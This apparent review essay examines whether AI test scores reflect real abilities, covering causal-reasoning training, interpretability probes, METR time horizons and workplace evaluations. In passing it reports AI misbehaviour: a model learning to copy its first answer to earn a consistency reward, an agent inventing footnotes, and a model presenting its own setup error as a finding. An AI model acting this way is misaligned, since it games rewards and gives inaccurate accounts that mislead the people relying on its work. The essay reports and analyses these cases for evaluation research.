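Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, used more varied practice. Their UniCo data consist of 66,603 questions of 18 types, covering all three of Pearl's levels, in the form of symbols, computer code or stories. Models learned from worked solutions by larger models. The next table compares UniCo with an older training set, CDCR, which consists largely of material from the causal benchmark CLadder. The scores are for Qwen3-4B on four outside tests, with the average over all seven that the researchers used:

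| Training data | CLadder | CaLM | ExecCF | Corr2Cause | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 59 | 59 | 32 | 58 |
| CDCR | 82 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 54 |
| UniCo | 79 | 70 | 77 | 48 | 68 |

The model trained with CDCR scored high on CLadder but was often worse than before on the other tests. Its CLadder score reflects a narrow skill, while UniCo's gains extend to several kinds of causal question. An evaluator who looked only at CLadder would have concluded that CDCR produced the better causal reasoner.

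Variety seems to be the reason. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 questions, practice on one form, such as code, raised scores by 20 points on that form but by only 8 on the other two. Practice on a mixture raised the average score by more than practice on a single form or level raised scores on that same form or level.

Dai and colleagues also found a shortcut that affects both training and tests. When they generated questions at random, 58% of those about interventions and counterfactuals had the same answer as a simpler question from a lower level, so a model could answer them correctly while confusing an intervention with an observation. The researchers cut this share to 38%. Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 29% of the questions with the shortcut and 17% of those without it.

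They argue that UniCo also gives models a "causal mindset" outside causal problems. To test this, they interfered with a model's written reasoning and checked whether the later steps and the answer remained coherent. On medical questions, which are far from the training tasks, Qwen3-4B passed 31% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. This is a large gain, but imitating careful solutions from larger models might have had the same effect whatever the subject. The rival training sets in the study were also causal, so comparing UniCo with them doesn't rule this out.

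Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen models on one of Pearl's levels and tested them on the others. In the models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning carried over to other levels better than fine-tuning did. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning and the fine-tuned ones had to answer at once. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, learned to skip the calculation and state an answer.

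In their written work, the larger models added up probabilities in smaller steps, made fewer arithmetic mistakes, and less often made conceptual errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. Only the last improvement is specific to causal reasoning. Counterfactual questions remained hard, and explaining the standard method in the prompt made little difference.

Rewarding a model for something that resembles causal reasoning can teach it a shortcut instead. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question, change a premise, change it back, and check whether the final answer matches the first. This check is useful because models with high accuracy aren't always consistent. But Lin and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for matching answers can learn to copy its first one.

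### Reading and editing a board inside a model

Training experiments can show that two skills improve together, but not what the skills share. To find that out, researchers study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They have to work out what the activations represent, because measuring how much they change isn't enough. On tasks that need little reasoning, Huan and colleagues found that activations had shifted almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 on their scale) as after fine-tuning (38.2), although the model trained with reinforcement learning had improved and the fine-tuned model had become far worse.

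The best-known attempt uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In a 2023 paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, although nobody had given it the rules or shown it a board.

The researchers then used *probing*. They recorded the model's activations during many games and trained a separate small program, the probe, to predict from them whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe succeeded on new games, so the activations contained information about the board. But a powerful probe might itself have calculated the board from traces of the moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later reduced this worry by showing that a very simple probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead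 of black or white.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, because it measures an association between the activations and the board. To test whether the model used the information, Li and colleagues intervened by editing the activations so that the probe classified a disc as the other colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, showing that the representation affects its output.

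A model can work out the board accurately by using many local rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite a later study that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello model rather than a single coherent procedure. They also tested their own Othello models on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a model with the architecture of today's language models scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without that training.

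The models often reconstructed a board that was wrong but had the right set of legal moves. They had apparently kept as much of the board as their original task required. This doesn't contradict the editing experiment, since a model can use a representation to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else.

### Orbits and rhymes

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. A model that had acquired the law should have needed few examples to learn this task.

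Its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, including one in which the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the orbit model had little chance of inferring that mass from positions, while the comparison model was given it. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance. The result is good evidence that a model can predict very well on one task using rules that don't extend to a closely related one. It is also consistent with the world-model theorems, which require success at many different goals.

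Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and took the rhyme into account only near the end. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted activations for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

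The model represented a future word and generated earlier words to fit it, which is foresight in a modest sense. The edits show that the model used this representation, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

Both models had learned to predict what comes next, though Claude was also trained as an assistant. Claude learned to plan its rhymes, but the orbit model didn't learn Newton's law. A possible reason is that planning helps more with prediction than knowing the force behind an orbit does. Lines of verse build up to their rhymes, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words before it. Knowing the force adds little when predicting regular orbits, which astronomers predicted well with Kepler's ellipses before Newton.

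### Planning in newer models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for similar planning in openly available Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an internal representation as planning only if it caused a particular later word and also shaped the words leading up to it. They found more planning in larger models. For example, a model that was going to write "accountant" represented that word early enough to choose "an" over "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

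*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar definition and reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe at the end of the first line could detect the coming rhyme, and the signal was clearer in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at that point with those from another couplet, the rhyme changed in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept drawing on information from the word they had to rhyme with.

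This is the clearest example of a representation that researchers can read but the model doesn't use. This result doesn't rule out planning in the other models, which might store a plan somewhere other than the end of the line. In Gemma-3-27B, five small components carried about 90% of the effect, so its planning mechanism for rhymes is quite specific.

That precision makes it possible to test whether the mechanism is broad, which the rhyme results alone can't show. If disabling the same five components also made Gemma worse at Blocksworld and at predicting the effects of an action, but not at recalling facts, planning would look like a shared ability. If only its rhyming got worse, the model would have a narrow skill for verse.

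Yang and colleagues' training method offers an indirect way to look for such sharing. If training on two subjects changes a model's parameters in similar directions, practice in one should help with the other. Choosing practice subjects partly by this similarity raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that ignored it. It can show that two subjects benefit from similar changes, but it doesn't identify the ability they have in common.

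Researchers also tend to explain the cases they can make sense of. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a couplet with one obvious rhyme is much easier to analyse than a long plan with many possible endings. The largest model in the 2026 studies has only 32 billion parameters. Planning became more common with size, so not finding it in a small model is weak evidence that the leading models lack it. Outsiders can't run these experiments on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because they have no access to the activations.

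## Whether test scores predict performance at real work

Outsiders can't look inside the leading commercial models, but they can check a test's predictive validity by giving the models real work and seeing whether those with the best scores do it best. If a causal quiz measures causal reasoning and not just skill at causal quizzes, models that score high on it should also be better at working out why a company's sales figures look wrong.

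ADeLe's demand ratings predict success on unseen benchmarks, but that doesn't show that they predict performance at real work. Forecasting tournaments are about real events, but every question has a clear answer, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what a good answer would look like.

### Grading models like employees

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes an Epoch AI researcher's attempt to hand three of his tasks to AI. Claude Code rebuilt the web page of an economic model, but many of the copy's predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many errors that the researcher would rather have started again. A ChatGPT agent copied a finished article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes. By then, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark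 of realistic tasks from 44 occupations.

Epoch AI has since expanded this into a larger test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Graders check each result by hand against a list of requirements for an employee's work. A score of 65% means the result met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch AI would hand a task over to AI only at 100%.

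Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making basic charts, once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the results don't show that AI can do none of the organisation's work.

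GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models' different strengths may explain part of the gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared their predecessors and found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Yet those two models had tied at 65% on Epoch AI's tasks in October, so different strengths don't always lead to different scores on real work.

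How models rank also depends on which jobs are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, though they call it bad at software engineering. Fable's lead at Epoch AI is therefore poor evidence that it is better at work in general.

In research tasks, the models all reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

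GPT-6 Astra made a causal reasoning error in the October round, when it mistook an effect of its own setup for a property of the models it was testing. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. It could have discovered the mistake by raising the limit and running the experiment again. Astra also repaired half the systems in ACED, where the instructions told it to look for causes. It may be able to reason about causes but fail to do so unless asked.

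### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. If a model succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks, its horizon is eight hours, even if the model needs only a few minutes for an eight-hour task.

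Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's older tasks were too short to measure horizons this long, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results from those tasks are unreliable above 16 hours.

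The November update also included tasks that are hard to score, on which models are improving but remain weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so work can presumably meet the bar without being useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

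Models' time horizons seem to be far shorter on companies' everyday work than on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR's method would give for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of ten hours would have a horizon of only 18 minutes on the company's own work.

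These ratios are uncertain. Naam derived the longer horizons from the Epoch index, not from METR's measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 80% of them, and a model with any weakness would have an 80% horizon of almost zero. Still, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

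The horizons also depend on human completion times, which METR knows only roughly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than an individual horizon estimate such as 27 hours.

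### What makes a long task hard

A long task may require foresight, because an early decision can ruin the work days later. It may also just offer more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If its 50% horizon is 27 hours, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of 23 minutes. If it then makes half as many fatal mistakes, all three times will double, even if it plans no better.

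METR's data don't fit this simple account well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, a model that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones. Difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes, so accumulated mistakes could matter more there. But longer tasks may also require more specialised knowledge, which has nothing to do with foresight or carelessness.

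Repeating each task would help separate these explanations. A model could reach a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks by always solving the same half of them, or by solving every task half the time. In the first case, the tasks it fails probably require something it lacks. In the second, it can do all of them but is unreliable, and learning to check its work might help more than learning to plan.

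To isolate foresight, testers could compare tasks of equal length that differ in how much the later steps depend on the early ones. If a model translates 50 unrelated letters, a mistake in the first doesn't affect the last. But if it designs a database and then builds 50 tools on top of it, a bad design can make the later tools impossible to build. If a model did well on the letters and badly on the database, but could build each tool when given a good design, it would lack foresight more than reliability.

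*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a related proposal to measure a task's difficulty by the time a large team would need. A team can divide up the letters and finish in an hour, but it can't start on the tools until somebody has designed the database. Team time would be a better guide to foresight than one person's time, though still a rough one. On METR's older tasks, which took a person up to about 20 hours, the two measures differed little.

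### Puzzle scores, user preferences and practical tasks

Dhar and colleagues tested more directly whether scores predict performance elsewhere. They compared models' scores on two puzzle tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with their results on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer; OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions; a test of extracting names and other details from text; and StackUnseen, which uses recent programming questions. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better on the rest. Dhar and colleagues conclude that tests of intelligence are poor predictors of what users care about.

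Their evidence is limited to charts for a small set of models from 2025 or earlier. With ten models, for example, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.89. The best models have since come close to full marks on both puzzle tests, so those scores can no longer predict much about how these models differ.

None of the comparisons involves a whole job, either. A vote on LMArena may reflect a friendly tone, and OpenBookQA is itself a multiple-choice benchmark. A puzzle test could fail to predict results on both and still predict how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar task at work. The study does show that a high ARC-AGI score can't replace testing a model on the task it will be used for.

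### Why tests and work disagree

One possible reason is that models lack context that employees have. Epoch AI's researcher blamed some faults in his AI-written article on Claude not knowing his preferences. At other times the information is available but scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks based on thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

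Missing context doesn't explain all of the models' failures. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer made a clean one. Epoch AI could measure how much context matters by giving skilled outsiders the same instructions and files as the models. If the outsiders also failed, the employee standard would depend on knowledge that the instructions leave out, but if they succeeded, the models would be missing something other than context.

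Real work may also have stricter standards than tests. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench, a software benchmark. A model's measured performance also depends heavily on whether partial success counts. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. A model can therefore seem nearly as good as an employee on average but produce very little that an employer would accept unchanged.

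The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses such an all-or-nothing standard for freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges found Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out, but part of the rise came from improvements to the harness. Scoring the same work by both standards, without telling the judges who produced it, would show how much of the gap between test scores and performance at real work comes from grading.

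Training aimed at tests is a third explanation, and there is some direct evidence for it. The data company Mercor wrote its own extension of GDPval and kept it private:

| Model | Public GDPval (%) | Mercor's version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
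| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they don't easily explain why Fable 5 went from last to first. Developers of the other models may have trained more on material that resembled the public tasks. To confirm this, Mercor would need to show that people find the two versions equally difficult, as was done for GSM1k, a test of school arithmetic.

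The remaining explanation is that models lack a broad ability that work requires and tests mostly don't, most likely the ability to judge the quality of open-ended work. Models settled for first attempts at Epoch AI, overrated their own output, designed evaluations that METR's staff couldn't use and scored arguments worse than people did. These tasks have little else in common, except that they are hard to score automatically and so hard to practise through reinforcement learning. For that reason, models may lack several narrow skills instead of one broad ability, in which case training a model to judge charts wouldn't make it better at judging experiments.

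METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a useful design for comparing models at work. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that others reached in eight with Opus 4.6. Because the task was the same and the assignment was random, the difference can't come from easier work or from better researchers choosing the newer model. The difference does partly reflect how well people work with each model, so a test of the models' own abilities would also need runs without people.

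Researchers could adapt this design to causal reasoning by planting a fault in a real project, such as an output limit that leaves 22% of answers blank. In some runs, they would ask the model only to complete the project. In others, they would show it the blank answers and ask what caused them. A model that failed in both cases would probably lack the necessary causal reasoning or technical knowledge. A model that found the cause only when asked would have the ability but not use it unprompted, so a quiz on causal reasoning would overstate how useful that ability is at work.
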